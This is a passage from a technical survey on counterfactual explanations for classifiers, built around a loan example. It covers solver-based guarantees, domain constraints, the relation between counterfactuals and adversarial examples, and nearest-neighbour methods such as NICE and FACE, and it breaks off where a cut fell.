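On the networks, the average support had 20.6 features, and only 17 per cent of features were free. In 22 per cent of cases, no feature was free, so the guarantee covered only the witness. Moving the witness away from the boundary reduced the share of such cases to 12 per cent and took about 4 milliseconds per prediction. On one data set, though, two-thirds of the explanations still covered only the witness.

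A support of 20 features is hard to turn into advice, because the guarantee applies only while each of them keeps its exact value. Suppose an applicant follows the explanation by getting a pay rise, which increases her bank balance. If the balance is in the support, the guarantee no longer applies, though the model may still approve her. The changed features must also match the witness exactly, so a guarantee for savings of 1.25 does not cover savings of 1.3. This exactness matters less for tree ensembles, because their output is constant between thresholds.

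A solver can also add a region to a counterfactual from DiCE, by computing an abductive explanation for the point that DiCE returns. The resulting regions were about as large as the new method's. However, in 23 per cent of cases on the trees and 9 per cent on the networks, at least one feature that DiCE had changed was free, meaning it could have kept its original value without affecting the new prediction. In the other cases, adding a region to DiCE's answer seems to give much the same benefit as the new method.

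### Why a support is sometimes unavoidable

It would be simpler to tell people only what to change, with a guarantee that holds whatever else happens. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that no method can always do this. They list nine properties that an explanation method might have and work out which combinations are possible. One impossible combination consists of these three:

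- the method returns an explanation for every prediction
- the explanation contains only values that differ from the original ones
- every input with those values gets a different prediction

A large support can result from the model itself, in which case no better algorithm would remove it. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. At (0, 0) the output is 0. Setting only one bit to 1 changes the output, but setting both to 1 does not. A conjunctive counterfactual explanation therefore has to specify both bits, as in "change the first bit and keep the second", which gives up the second property and covers only the witness.

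Amgoud and Cooper also distinguish sufficient reasons, which are new values that would change the decision, from necessary reasons, which are current values without which the decision would have been different. Some necessary reasons are global, meaning they hold for a whole class. In the three-bit example, x3 = 0 is a global necessary reason for the output 0, because every input with x3 = 1 gives 1. The value x2 = 0 is necessary only locally, at (1, 0, 0). The two-bit model has no global necessary reason for either output. The axioms distinguish five types of counterfactual, and nearly all existing methods produce the same type, a local kind of sufficient reason.

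### The model has to be open

To prove that every input in a region gets the same prediction, a solver needs the model itself, written as equations or logical conditions. Querying the model as a black box is not enough, because 60 yes-or-no features give about 10¹⁸ inputs, far too many to try. Liu and Lorini acknowledge that all the classifiers they treat are essentially "white box".

A bank could still run the solver itself without showing applicants the model. Model size is a harder obstacle, since the largest network in the experiments had 1,121 parameters, only slightly more than the law-school network of Wachter and colleagues. The proof also applies only to the model that the solver received, so it does not cover the new model when the bank retrains.

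### Domain constraints as a realism condition

None of the formulas above requires inputs to be in-distribution, so the solver may choose the unrealistic (0, 1.25) as a witness for the loan applicant. Supports can also be too large, because the guarantee has to hold even for inputs that could never occur.

Logical definitions can handle both problems by including domain constraints, rules that every possible input satisfies. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, add them to abductive explanations by treating the model as undefined on impossible inputs. In one of their examples, a company shortlists a student who took probability and artificial intelligence but not logic. Without constraints, the explanation needs all three facts. With the constraint that the artificial intelligence course requires probability, "artificial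 intelligence and no logic" is enough.

Their program explains the formula "if the constraint holds, the model gives this prediction". Every explanation found without the constraint contains one found with it, so constraints can shorten explanations but never force longer ones. Using "and" instead of "if" would count impossible inputs as having the other prediction and give the longest explanations.

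In a counterfactual explanation, the witness must satisfy the constraint, and the guarantee must cover only inputs that satisfy it. In the three-bit example, if x2 can be 1 only when x1 is 1, the input (0, 1, 0) is impossible, so changing x2 no longer needs x1 as a support. If instead x3 can be 1 only when x2 is 1, the witness (1, 0, 1) is impossible, so changing x3 alone is no longer an explanation.

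For the loan applicant, the band |x1 − x2| ≤ 0.5 is a pair of linear inequalities that a solver can handle directly. It rules out both single-feature changes and also invalidates the argument for skipping the changed features in the algorithm's second step. With (0.6, 1) as the witness, savings of 1 alone are enough, because everyone in the band with those savings has an income and a score of at least 0.5. The argument for skipping relies on returning income to 0, but (0, 1) is outside the band. If the algorithm still skipped the changed features, its guarantee would be correct but would include an unnecessary condition on income.

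Constraints can create redundant explanations too. In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2024) consider a model that gives a positive output for anyone who is a woman or pregnant. For a pregnant woman, "woman" and "pregnant" are each sufficient, but "pregnant" is redundant because every pregnant person in their example is a woman. They discard any explanation if another applies to all the same possible inputs and more. This can greatly shorten the list, since the number of redundant explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features, but it also makes finding an explanation harder in the worst case.

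An expert can write down the constraints, or they can be extracted from data, as in work by Yu and others (2023) that Ignatiev and colleagues cite. If an extracted constraint holds only because the data are missing some cases, the guarantee can fail for someone who violates it.

Cooper and Amgoud show that the model can stay a black box if each explanation is checked only against a sample of recorded cases. The time needed grows only polynomially with the number of cases and features. But the guarantee covers only the sample, and explanations for different predictions can contradict each other outside it. If a sample contains mice and eagles, "it gives milk" may explain why a mouse is classified as a mammal and "it lays eggs" why an eagle is not, but these explanations contradict each other for a platypus, which gives milk and lays eggs.

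## Adversarial examples: the same search under different conditions

An adversarial example is an input close to a real one for which the changed prediction is wrong. A solver cannot establish that the prediction is wrong, because it can prove only what the model predicts, such as that it approves every applicant in some region. Freiesleben imagines a postal service that uses a network to read handwritten digits and pays the sender €5 whenever it misdirects an item. If a few stray dots around a 0 make the network read a 5, an attacker who discovers this can print the dots on parcels and collect the money. Researchers have 3-D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle, and designed a sticker that made image-recognition software report a toaster.

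The attacker wants a small change to the input that changes the output, and so does a refused loan applicant. Freiesleben writes both searches as one problem:

minimise d(x, x') + λ·d'(M(x'), y_T)

This is a general form of Wachter's objective, where d' is the distance between the prediction and the desired output. The formula doesn't depend on whether the prediction at x' is correct. Wachter and colleagues noticed the overlap in 2017 and described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name".

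### Distance, realism, meaning and aims

Wachter and colleagues still saw two differences between adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations. The standard attacks used unsuitable distance measures, which favoured tiny changes to many variables. The altered images also lay outside the space of real images, so they did not describe possible worlds.

A simple image classifier shows how much the choice of distance matters. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. As in the loan example, the score has to rise by 5 points. Flipping 50 pixels between black and white is enough, but anyone would notice it. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.064 is also enough, and is hard to see. The L1 distance is about 50 in both cases, but the L2 distance is 7.1 for the visible change and 1.8 for the faint one, so an L2 search returns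 the faint one.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both of these differences. They cite work by Su and others (2019) in which changing a single pixel was enough, for most images, to make a network choose at least one wrong class. Such a change is as sparse as possible and still explains nothing to a viewer. As for possible worlds, some adversarial images continue to fool networks after someone prints them and photographs the prints with a cheap camera. (Freiesleben adds that a bad print or a different camera angle can also spoil an attack that works on the image file.)

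Browne and Swift conclude that the two searches are formally equivalent and differ in what their features mean. A loan applicant knows what income is, but a viewer can't learn from the redness of one pixel why a network labelled a photograph "building". They suggest that a counterfactual could explain an image if it referred to meaningful units inside the network. For example, the label would have been "car" if the unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. They concede that researchers have found a clear meaning for only some units, and that one unit responded to cats, foxes and cars.

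But an attack can also use meaningful features. In another example from Freiesleben, an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. Everyone understands the change, but it still leads the model to a wrong prediction. He also cites Ballet and others (2019), who asked experts which features in tabular data were irrelevant to a decision so that an attack could alter those. Browne and Swift could reply that the pets example explains the model very well because it exposes a fault. That seems right, but then one input can be both an explanation and an attack. Their account helps to predict whether people will understand a change, not whether the new prediction is wrong.

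Verma and colleagues say the terms "counterfactual explanation" and "adversarial example" are not interchangeable, because the two have different aims. An attacker usually wants a change nobody can see, and often pushes the input far past the decision boundary so that the model is confidently wrong. Someone who needs an explanation wants a few clear changes. Verma and colleagues accept that single-pixel attacks are an exception, and add that researchers who study attacks rarely consider whether the change is realistic or whether a person could act on it.

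Freiesleben objects that these aims belong to the person using the input. An attacker may want a realistic input because it is less likely to arouse suspicion, and an applicant may ask for a counterfactual to cheat. If aims defined the two concepts, the same altered application could be a counterfactual or an adversarial example depending on who used it. The aims do help explain why researchers in the two fields choose different distances.

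### Freiesleben's definitions

Freiesleben instead defines the terms by properties of the inputs. In the notation of the loan example, an input x' is:

- an alternative to x if M(x') ≠ M(x)
- an ε-alternative if it is an alternative and d(x', x) < ε
- a counterfactual if no alternative is closer to x
- misclassified if M(x') differs from the true label of x'
- an adversarial if it is an ε-alternative and misclassified

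A counterfactual explanation presents a counterfactual in a form that a person can understand, and an adversarial example depicts an adversarial. The targeted versions also require the model to give a chosen output, M(x') = y_T. If the model has two possible outputs and was right about x, an adversarial is a nearby input for which the prediction changes but the correct answer stays the same.

His main argument is that a perfect classifier, which gives the true label to every input that has one, can have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. A search that starts from an image of a 3 might return a 9 that looks much like it. That 9 is a counterfactual, but it isn't adversarial because the classifier labels it correctly. The same would hold for the loan model if people repaid exactly when 3x1 + 4x2 was at least 5. The point (0.6, 0.8) would be a counterfactual, and no adversarial example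 would exist at any distance.

This shows that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are different concepts. The two searches can still be the same computation, because the search runs identically on a perfect classifier and a flawed one. Someone has to check the true label to find out whether the returned input is an adversarial example.

Some inputs have no true label, either because experts disagree or because the input is too unrealistic to judge. A square of random pixels is not a digit, so by these definitions it cannot be an adversarial example, whatever the network predicts.

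The true label also belongs to the input, not to the person who submits it. The application with two invented pets is misclassified because pets have no effect on repayment. If the applicant instead invents a high income, her form describes somebody who would repay, so the model classifies it correctly. She has committed fraud, but her form is not an adversarial example, because the definition covers only errors of the model.

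### Wrong approvals among realistic applicants

To give the loan example a true label, suppose that applicants repay if and only if x1 + x2 is at least 1.5. Income and savings then count equally, while the model gives savings more weight. The model approves every input in this table. The last column uses L2 distance and ε = 1.5.

| Input | In the band | x1 + x2 | Would repay | L2 distance | Freiesleben's terms |
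|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | yes | 1.40 | no | 1.00 | counterfactual and adversarial |
| (3/7, 13/14) | yes | 1.36 | no | 1.02 | adversarial |
| (0.75, 0.75) | yes | 1.50 | yes | 1.06 | ε-alternative |
| (0, 1.25) | no | 1.25 | no | 1.25 | adversarial, if it has a true label |
| (1.67, 0) | no | 1.67 | yes | 1.67 | alternative |

The sample point (3/7, 13/14) is the nearest in-distribution point, by L1 distance, that the model approves. That approval is wrong, so the in-distribution condition does not exclude adversarial examples. The condition does exclude (1.67, 0), which the model classifies correctly. If out-of-distribution inputs have no true label, only in-distribution inputs can be adversarial.

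Whether an input has adversarial examples also depends on the choice of ε. With ε = 1, the applicant has none, because her nearest approval is at a distance of exactly 1. A claim that a model has no adversarial examples near an input is therefore incomplete without a value for ε.

This model misclassifies few realistic applicants, only those in a thin triangle with corners near (3/7, 13/14), (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5). But the triangle runs along the decision boundary, where a search for the smallest change stops. Within the band, the only point on the boundary where the approval is right is (1, 0.5). An applicant who follows the advice to reach (0.6, 0.8), for example, receives a loan and then defaults. A model can therefore have high accuracy and still give mostly wrong predictions for its counterfactuals.

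The class-conditional version of the condition would exclude the triangle, because nobody there repays. In real lending, people with the same figures can have different outcomes, so some borrowers may repay even where most default.

A margin on the target helps in this case. If the bank requires a predicted approval probability of at least 0.59 instead of 0.5, the nearest approval by L2 distance is an applicant who would repay. This works only because the model's errors are confined to a narrow strip. Attacks that go far past the boundary produce wrong predictions with high confidence, so a high probability is not generally evidence that the prediction is right.

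True labels are much easier to get for digits than for loans. Anyone can see that an altered 0 is still a 0. Browne and Swift observe that a loan decision has no such independent ground truth, because the prediction itself determines what happens. An applicant whom the bank refuses never gets the chance to repay that loan.

Freiesleben hopes to replace the true label with causal knowledge. He suggests treating adversarial examples as small changes to causally irrelevant features that still affect the prediction. The invented pets fit this description, but (0.6, 0.8) does not, because income and savings both affect repayment and the model has weighted them badly. A test for irrelevant features would miss this wrong approval. To catch it, someone would have to know how strongly each feature affects repayment.

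### Whether a counterfactual has to be the closest

Freiesleben's second distinction, which he considers less important, is that a counterfactual must be as close to x as possible, while an adversarial example only has to be within ε. An attacker may even prefer more distance, because adversarial examples farther past the boundary tend to work on other models too, including models the attacker has never queried.

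A counterfactual explanation can mislead if it isn't the closest one. Suppose a model that ignores gender rejects a woman's application but would approve either of two altered versions. The farther version makes the same changes as the closer one and also changes her gender to male. If she saw only the farther version, she would reasonably conclude that her gender had counted against her.

Taken literally, this requirement conflicts with the in-distribution condition. In the loan example, the closest approved input by L1 distance is (0, 1.25), which is unrealistic. The realistic input (3/7, 13/14) is farther away, so it would not be a counterfactual. Freiesleben calls presenting such an input in contrast to x a contrastive explanation.

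He partly allows for this, arguing that anyone who accepts a farther input either ignores a better explanation or admits that the distance does not fully measure relevance. The bank could admit this and treat every point outside the band as infinitely far away, which would make (3/7, 13/14) the closest approved point. But a researcher who can choose the distance after the search can make almost any alternative the closest. The requirement constrains the choice only if the researcher fixes the distance, including any rule about realism, before the search.

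The gender example also supports a weaker requirement, that the set of changes be subset-minimal. The farther application is misleading because the applicant could undo one of its changes and still be approved, and the weaker requirement is enough to exclude it. The point (3/7, 13/14) meets this requirement, since undoing the income change lowers the score to −1.29 and undoing the savings change lowers it to −3.71. A definition can therefore trade some closeness for realism without admitting superfluous changes. It still needs to limit the size of the changes, because (0, 1000) changes only one feature and is also subset-minimal.

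Freiesleben states that a counterfactual exists whenever an alternative does, but this can fail for continuous features. Suppose an approved applicant at (1, 1) asks what would have led to a refusal. The model refuses only scores below 0, and for every refusal there is another slightly closer to the applicant, so none is the closest. Rounding the figures to whole pounds solves the problem.

### How similar the methods' outputs are

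Researchers can also compare what the algorithms from the two fields return. Pawelczyk and colleagues first did this mathematically for a linear score f(x) = w·x + b. One of the attacks they chose was DeepFool, which moves an input straight towards the decision boundary. For a linear score its step is

δ = −f(x)·w/‖w‖²

With weight λ on the distance, Wachter's squared penalty gives the step δ = m·w/(λ + ‖w‖²), where m is the target score minus f(x). If the target score is 0, then m = −f(x), and this step differs from the adversarial step only by the λ in the denominator. As λ approaches 0, the two steps become identical, and in the loan example both lead to (0.6, 0.8).

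In their 2021 version, Pawelczyk and colleagues claimed exact equality at one positive weight, the erroneous value discussed earlier. In the version published in 2022, they dropped that value and took the limit.

They also analysed an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which for two classes minimises

c·max(0, −2f(x')) + ‖x' − x‖²

In the loan example, a weight c below 0.2 gives the step c·(3, 4), which falls short of the boundary. At 0.2 the step is (0.6, 0.8), which reaches it. The penalty is zero once the model approves, so a longer step would only add distance, and the attack returns (0.6, 0.8) at every weight from 0.2 upwards. It therefore agrees with Wachter's method at all of these weights. Pawelczyk and colleagues find agreement only at 0.2 because they apply the formula c·w to higher weights as well.

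We should expect the three methods to agree, because each looks for the approved point at the smallest straight-line distance, and a flat boundary has only one such point. Whether that point is adversarial depends on which applicants repay. If applicants repaid whenever x1 + x2 reached 1.2, the model would be right to approve (0.6, 0.8), so the point would not be adversarial, though all three methods would still return it.

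#### Natural adversarial examples

Some attacks also aim for realism. Zhao and others (2018) introduced natural adversarial examples, which come from searching the codes of a generative model. With encoder I and generator G, their attack looks for the code z' that minimises

‖z' − I(x)‖ subject to M(G(z')) ≠ M(x)

C-CHVAE, the counterfactual method that searches the codes of a variational autoencoder, looks for the smallest change δ to the code:

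‖δ‖ subject to M(G(I(x) + δ)) ≠ M(x)

It can also hold protected features fixed. If no features are protected and both methods use the same encoder and generator, substituting δ for z' − I(x) turns the first problem into the second. Pawelczyk and colleagues use this substitution to prove that the two are equivalent.

With the one-number code from the loan example, G(z) = (z, z), both methods return about (0.71, 0.71). This point is in the middle of the band, and x1 + x2 is 1.43, so the applicant would default. The model wrongly approves this input, even though it is as natural as the generator can make it.

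In practice, both methods sample codes at increasing distances from the original until one changes the prediction, so they can return different inputs. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that the two results are at most L(r₁ + r₂) apart, where r₁ and r₂ are the distances at which the searches succeeded and L limits how quickly the generator's output can change with the code.

#### The experiments

Pawelczyk and colleagues then compared the methods on census records, COMPAS (data about criminal defendants) and German credit records, using a logistic regression and a small neural network on each dataset. For every person, they calculated the rank correlation between the changes made by a counterfactual method and those made by an attack. A value of 1 means that both methods put the features in the same order. The last column of the table covers all pairs of one gradient method and one generative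 method.

| Data and model | Wachter and Carlini–Wagner | Wachter and DeepFool | C-CHVAE and natural attack | Across the two families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.57–0.68 |
| COMPAS, network | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.65–0.71 |
| Census, logistic | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Census, network | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.63–0.74 |
| German credit, logistic | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.44–0.57 |
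| German credit, network | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.71–0.72 |

The paper reports correlations of 0.90 to 1.00 within families, counting only each counterfactual method's best match. The full range within families is 0.88 to 1.00, still well above most of the values across families. How a method searches therefore has a large effect on its output.

However, the set-up made agreement more likely. The natural attack used C-CHVAE's autoencoder instead of its original type of generator, so the fourth column nearly compares a method with itself. All the methods could change any feature and used L2 distance instead of the scaled L1 distance that Wachter and colleagues recommended. The experiment therefore removed sparsity and protected features, two of the main ways in which explanations usually differ from attacks.

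Rank correlation also ignores the size of a change, so a method that moved everyone twice as far as another could still score 1 against it. The researchers added a second measure, the share of cases in which two outputs almost coincided, and again found closer agreement within families. Neither measure uses true labels, so the results cannot show how many of the counterfactuals, or even of the supposed attacks, received a wrong prediction.

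Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether decision makers trick their own models when they issue counterfactual explanations. In the loan example with the repayment rule of 1.5, the bank tricks its own model when it recommends (0.6, 0.8), but would not if it recommended (0.75, 0.75).

Freiesleben is cautious about using attack algorithms to produce explanations. Many attackers can only query a model, so they train an imitation of it and attack that, which works because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. But an explanation that describes the imitation may be false of the model that made the decision. He also notes that explainers are more likely than attackers to have full access to a model, yet in the research he surveyed, papers on explanations tended to assume black-box access, while papers on attacks tended to assume full access.

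### Why robust models give more meaningful counterfactuals

A search on an ordinary image classifier usually finds an attack, while the same search on tabular data often finds a usable explanation. Freiesleben attributes this mainly to the size of the input space. Real images occupy a tiny part of that space, and images from different classes tend to be far apart. The nearest input with a different prediction is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, and the model is unreliable on such inputs. Tabular data have fewer features with simpler relations between them, and a sparse change often leaves those relations intact.

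Researchers disagree about the underlying cause of adversarial examples. The explanations in the work Freiesleben cites include rare regions of the data, the near-linearity of neural networks, and decision boundaries that lie at an angle close to the data. Ilyas and others (2019) argue instead that training data contain patterns that predict the class well but can be reversed by a tiny change. People don't use these patterns, so a change to them looks meaningless even though the patterns the model has learned are real.

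If this last account is right, it helps to explain the effect of adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked inputs with the correct labels. A linear model shows how this works. Suppose feature i has an average value of μ_i in one class and −μ_i in the other. Giving it a positive weight w_i raises the average score in favour of the right class by w_i·μ_i. An attacker who can change each feature by up to η takes away w_i·η, which leaves

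w_i(μ_i − η)

The weight helps under attack only if μ_i is greater than η, but in ordinary training it helps whenever μ_i is above zero. A faint pattern with μ_i = 0.02 in each pixel can be a strong clue when summed over 784 pixels, but an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.064 can reverse it. A model trained against such attacks does better if it ignores the pattern.

A counterfactual for the robust model then has to change features that differ between the classes by more than the attacker can hide. In an image, these are more likely to be features a person can see, such as the extra stroke that turns a 5 into a 6. The change also has to be larger, because small changes no longer alter the prediction. This argument is about averages in a linear model, so it does not guarantee that every counterfactual for a deep network will make sense.

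A robustly trained model may be less accurate on ordinary data because it ignores some predictive patterns. It is also a different model, so its counterfactuals do not explain the original model's decisions. Someone auditing a bank's past refusals, for example, needs explanations of the classifier that the bank used.

### Searching in a generator's coordinates

A generative model can make counterfactuals more meaningful without any change to the classifier. When a search follows the gradient among codes, each step passes through the generator. Write J for the matrix of the generator's derivatives and ∇f for the gradient of the score with respect to the input. For a small step, the input then moves in the direction

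J·Jᵀ·∇f

instead of the direction ∇f. A generator with two codes shows the effect on the loan applicant:

G(z, u) = (z + 0.2u, z − 0.2u)

Changing the code z moves her along the band, and changing u moves her across it. Unlike the generator with a one-number code, this one can produce every possible input, including the unrealistic (0, 1.25).

An ordinary gradient search moves her in the direction (3, 4). The search among codes moves her in the direction (6.96, 7.04), almost straight along the band, and reaches an approval near (0.71, 0.72). A change in u has a fifth of the effect of an equal change in z, and the formula squares this factor, so movement across the band gets 4 per cent of the weight of movement along it. The generator reduces movement in directions where real applicants vary little, but does not prevent it. For images, those directions include most of the faint noise that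 attacks rely on.

*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) uses a diffusion model in a similar role. The method builds ordinary attacks through the diffusion model, which is meant to filter out fine-grained noise and unrealistic changes. Because the filter is separate from the classifier, the method can examine classifiers with or without robust training.

The generator cannot supply the true label. At (0.71, 0.72), x1 + x2 is still only 1.43, so the applicant gets the loan and defaults. Filtering can also remove evidence about the classifier. If a network responds to faint noise, the unfiltered attack shows this but the filtered image may not, so a developer who wants to know how someone could fool the network should look at both.

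## Nearest-neighbour explanations: showing a real case instead

A bank can explain a refusal by showing the applicant a real case from its files instead of an invented one. It might choose the most similar applicant whom the model also refused, called the nearest like neighbour. This supports the refusal as a precedent would, by showing that the model treated a similar case the same way. Or it might choose the most similar applicant whom the model approved, called the nearest unlike neighbour. The differences between the two applicants then suggest what could have changed the prediction.

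Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, illustrate this with a drink-driving app like the one Warren and colleagues later used in their experiment. A man weighing 80 kg has drunk 6 units in an hour on an empty stomach, and the app predicts that he is over the limit. Showing him a similar man who failed a breath test makes the prediction more believable, but doesn't tell him what would change it. Showing him a man who matched him in every other detail, but took an hour and a half to drink the same amount and was under the limit, suggests that waiting might help. If the app instead shows a woman who was under the limit after drinking 6.5 units over three hours on a full stomach, four features differ, and he cannot tell which of them mattered.

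### The same minimisation over recorded cases

Write D for the set of recorded cases. The nearest unlike neighbour is the solution to

minimise d(x, x') subject to M(x') = y_T and x' ∈ D

This is the usual search for a counterfactual, except that x' must come from D instead of from all possible inputs. *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2022) defines counterfactuals for graphs, such as molecules, in much the same way, as the most similar members of a candidate set that have a different prediction. Some of the methods it covers take the candidates from the dataset.

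A solution exists if D contains at least one case with the target prediction. A program can find it by running the model on every record and comparing distances, without gradients, density estimates or penalty weights.

A nearest-neighbour explanation uses a real case, but that case may be an outlier, which its Local Outlier Factor can reveal. *CEL* (2026), a benchmark library, measures plausibility by log-likelihood under a fitted density model, so an outlier should score badly even though it is a real case.

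A recorded case can never be closer to x than the best synthetic one, because the synthetic search also covers every recorded case. Suppose the nearest approved applicant in the bank's records is at (0.9, 1.3). (These records are not the nine used earlier to compare measures of density.) Her score is 2.9, and her income and savings differ by 0.4, so she is inside the band of real applicants. The total change from (0, 0) is 2.2, compared with 1.25 for the closest approved input of any kind and about 1.36 for the closest one inside the band. With more records the bank might find a closer neighbour, but none closer than about 1.36, because all real applicants are inside the band.

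Nothing in the problem requires the neighbour to differ in only a few features, and more records may not help, since two people seldom have exactly the same income. In Isa and colleagues' study of breast-cancer patients, the nearest training case in the target class differed from the patient in 55.68 features on average. The paper gives the number of input features as 180 in one place and 62 in another, so the share that differed is uncertain, but a list of 55 differences is too long for any doctor to use.

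### Unlike in prediction or in recorded outcome

An "unlike" neighbour can be a case with a different model prediction or one with a different recorded outcome. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) uses the prediction, while Keane and Smyth pair cases by their class in the dataset.

To explain the model, a real case should be chosen by the model's prediction rather than the recorded decision. Suppose a loan officer approved somebody at (0.6, 0.7) before the bank adopted its model. She is recorded as approved, but the model gives her a score of −0.4 and would refuse her. If the bank presented her as an example of someone the model accepts, it would tell the applicant something false.

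In the opposite mismatch, the model approves an applicant who defaults. This happens with the applicant at (0.6, 0.8), because the previous section's rule for repayment is that x1 + x2 is at least 1.5. An explanation that uses her is still true of the model, but it is poor advice. *NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2021) avoids both problems by using only neighbours that the model puts in the other class and whose recorded label matches that prediction. The applicant at (0.9, 1.3) meets both requirements.

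### How rare sparse pairs are

Keane and Smyth call a counterfactual "good" if it differs from the original in at most two features. They based this limit on research into how people learn categories, not on tests of explanations. The user studies described earlier give it mixed support.

They compared cases on opposite sides of each class boundary in 20 common datasets to find out how often real data contain such counterfactuals. In 17 of the datasets, the share of pairs with at most two differences rounded to zero. The highest share was 1.5 per cent, in data on blood alcohol.

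These figures make good neighbours look rarer than they are. They count any difference in a number as a change, however small. They are also percentages of all pairs, although each case needs only one good partner. The abalone dataset has 4,177 cases and 15.6 million pairs, or about 3,700 possible partners per case. If every case had exactly one good partner, the share of good pairs would be 0.03 per cent, which the table would show as zero. When Keane and Smyth ignored differences below a small tolerance, just over 20 per cent of the abalone cases had a good partner. In a liver disease dataset the figure was 4 per cent, so most people in it would still get a long list of differences.

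### Reusing known pairs

Keane and Smyth's remedy is to adapt the good pairs that do exist. *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (2021), a follow-up paper, treats each pair as a template that indicates which features to change and which to leave alone. The method works as follows:

1. It collects all pairs of cases that belong to different classes and differ in at most two features.
2. For a new applicant, it finds the pair whose first member is most like her.
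3. It copies the differing features from the pair's other member and keeps her own values for the rest.
4. It runs the model on the result. If the prediction has not changed, it tries the values of the same features from her nearest neighbours in the target class, one neighbour after another.

Suppose the bank's records include a refused applicant at (0.9, 0.5) as well as the approved one at (0.9, 1.3). These two applicants differ only in savings, so the method copies the approved applicant's savings of 1.3 to the applicant at (0, 0). The model approves the resulting point, (0, 1.3), which differs from the original in only one feature but is far outside the band. Keane and Smyth expect this method to give more plausible counterfactuals because every value comes from a real case, but the combination of those values may still be unrealistic, as it is here.

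They tested the method on five datasets. On average, about 11 per cent of cases had a good counterfactual in the records. Copying from the most similar pair raised this to just over 40 per cent, and trying further neighbours raised it to just under 94 per cent. On a wine dataset with 6,400 cases, the share rose from 6 to almost 90 per cent. The counterfactuals produced by trying further neighbours were about 1.1 times as far from the original case as the good ones already in the data. The experiment did not measure plausibility or involve users.

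### NICE: copying features from the neighbour

NICE always finds a counterfactual, provided that the data contain a correctly classified case of the other class. Its designers had uses such as customs control in mind, where Belgium alone processes about 9.5 declarations a second and an officer needs an explanation for every one that the model flags. NICE goes through these steps:

1. It finds the nearest correctly classified case with the other prediction.
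2. It lists the features on which this neighbour differs from x.
3. It tries copying each listed feature into x, one at a time, and keeps the copy with the highest reward.
4. It runs the model on the result, stops if the prediction has changed, and otherwise returns to step 3 with the remaining features.

If no partial copy works, NICE eventually copies everything and arrives at the neighbour, which has the other prediction by construction.

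The reward depends on what the user wants. One version rewards the gain in the model's score from each copied feature, which favours sparsity. For the applicant at (0, 0), copying income raises the score from −5 to −2.3, while copying savings raises it to 0.2. NICE therefore copies savings and stops at (0, 1.3). This changes one feature instead of two and reduces the total change from 2.2 to 1.3, slightly more than the minimum of 1.25 because NICE copies the neighbour's savings exactly. But (0, 1.3) is outside the band, and by the repayment rule such a person would default, so the model is wrong to approve this input even though it was right to approve the neighbour.

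In a second version, the reward is the gain per unit of distance. In a third, it is the gain multiplied by the reduction in an autoencoder's reconstruction error. With the simple autoencoder described earlier, which replaces income and savings with their average, copying savings raises the error from 0 to 0.92 and copying income raises it to 0.64. Because the error rises, both rewards are negative: 5.2 × (−0.92), or about −4.8, for savings and 2.7 × (−0.64), or about −1.7, for income. NICE copies income first because its reward is higher. The model's decision is still a refusal, so NICE then copies savings and ends at the real applicant.

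That is a sensible answer here, but the formula has a flaw. When every available copy raises the error, a larger gain in the score lowers the reward, so this version can select a feature because its gain is small.

#### Measured results

Brughmans and colleagues compared four versions of NICE with six other methods on 40 datasets. For each dataset, they explained 200 predictions for a neural network and a random forest. The table gives some of the neural network results. Coverage is the share of cases with a valid counterfactual. The other columns are average ranks among the ten methods, where lower is better. Plausibility is based on reconstruction error.

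| Method | Coverage | Sparsity | Distance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour unchanged | 100% | 5.17 | 5.10 | 3.10 |
| NICE, sparsity version | 100% | 1.42 | 1.86 | 4.07 |
| NICE, plausibility version | 100% | 3.33 | 3.48 | 3.27 |
| Keane and Smyth | 62.7% | 4.39 | 5.34 | 6.66 |
| DiCE | 70.1% | 3.67 | 4.85 | 6.61 |

The unchanged neighbour did best on plausibility and poorly on sparsity and distance, as we would expect from the minimisation over D. Its advantage in plausibility comes partly from the autoencoder having been trained on the same records. Copying only some features greatly improved sparsity and distance but made the result less plausible. The sparsity version took about 15 milliseconds per explanation. DiCE took more than two minutes, but it had to work without the model's gradients.

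A method that finds no counterfactual for a case gets the worst result in every column for that case. This probably explains why Keane and Smyth's method ranks only in the middle for sparsity even though it never changes more than two features. Its coverage was 62.7 per cent here and 48.3 per cent for the random forest, far below the 94 per cent in the original experiment. The drop could be due to the implementation, since Brughmans and colleagues wrote their own version of the method, or to harder data, since several of their datasets have dozens of features.

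They also checked whether counterfactuals for the neural network changed the random forest's prediction. The unchanged neighbour did so in 94.3 per cent of cases, compared with 68.3 per cent for the sparsity version. The figure was 85.6 per cent for the What-If Tool, which returns the nearest training case with a different prediction but does not require its label to be correct. Requiring a correct label therefore seems to make counterfactuals more robust, though the tool also scales distance differently. The high figures are unsurprising because the random forest was trained on the same labelled records.

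In the newer comparison by Isa and colleagues, NICE changed 11.87 features on average, while their method changed 2.37. Their method ends by restoring the original value of each feature whose change isn't necessary for the new prediction, and NICE has no such step. The evidence is weak, because it covers 60 patients from one dataset and the version of NICE they tested copied features in a fixed order of importance instead of testing them at each step.

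### FACE: a path through recorded cases

A recorded neighbour may be close to the applicant and still be hard to reach. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, look for a recorded case that a chain of other records connects to her. Their method takes four steps:

1. It joins two records if they are at most ε apart and the step between them is allowed. A user can forbid steps that change a person's sex, for example.
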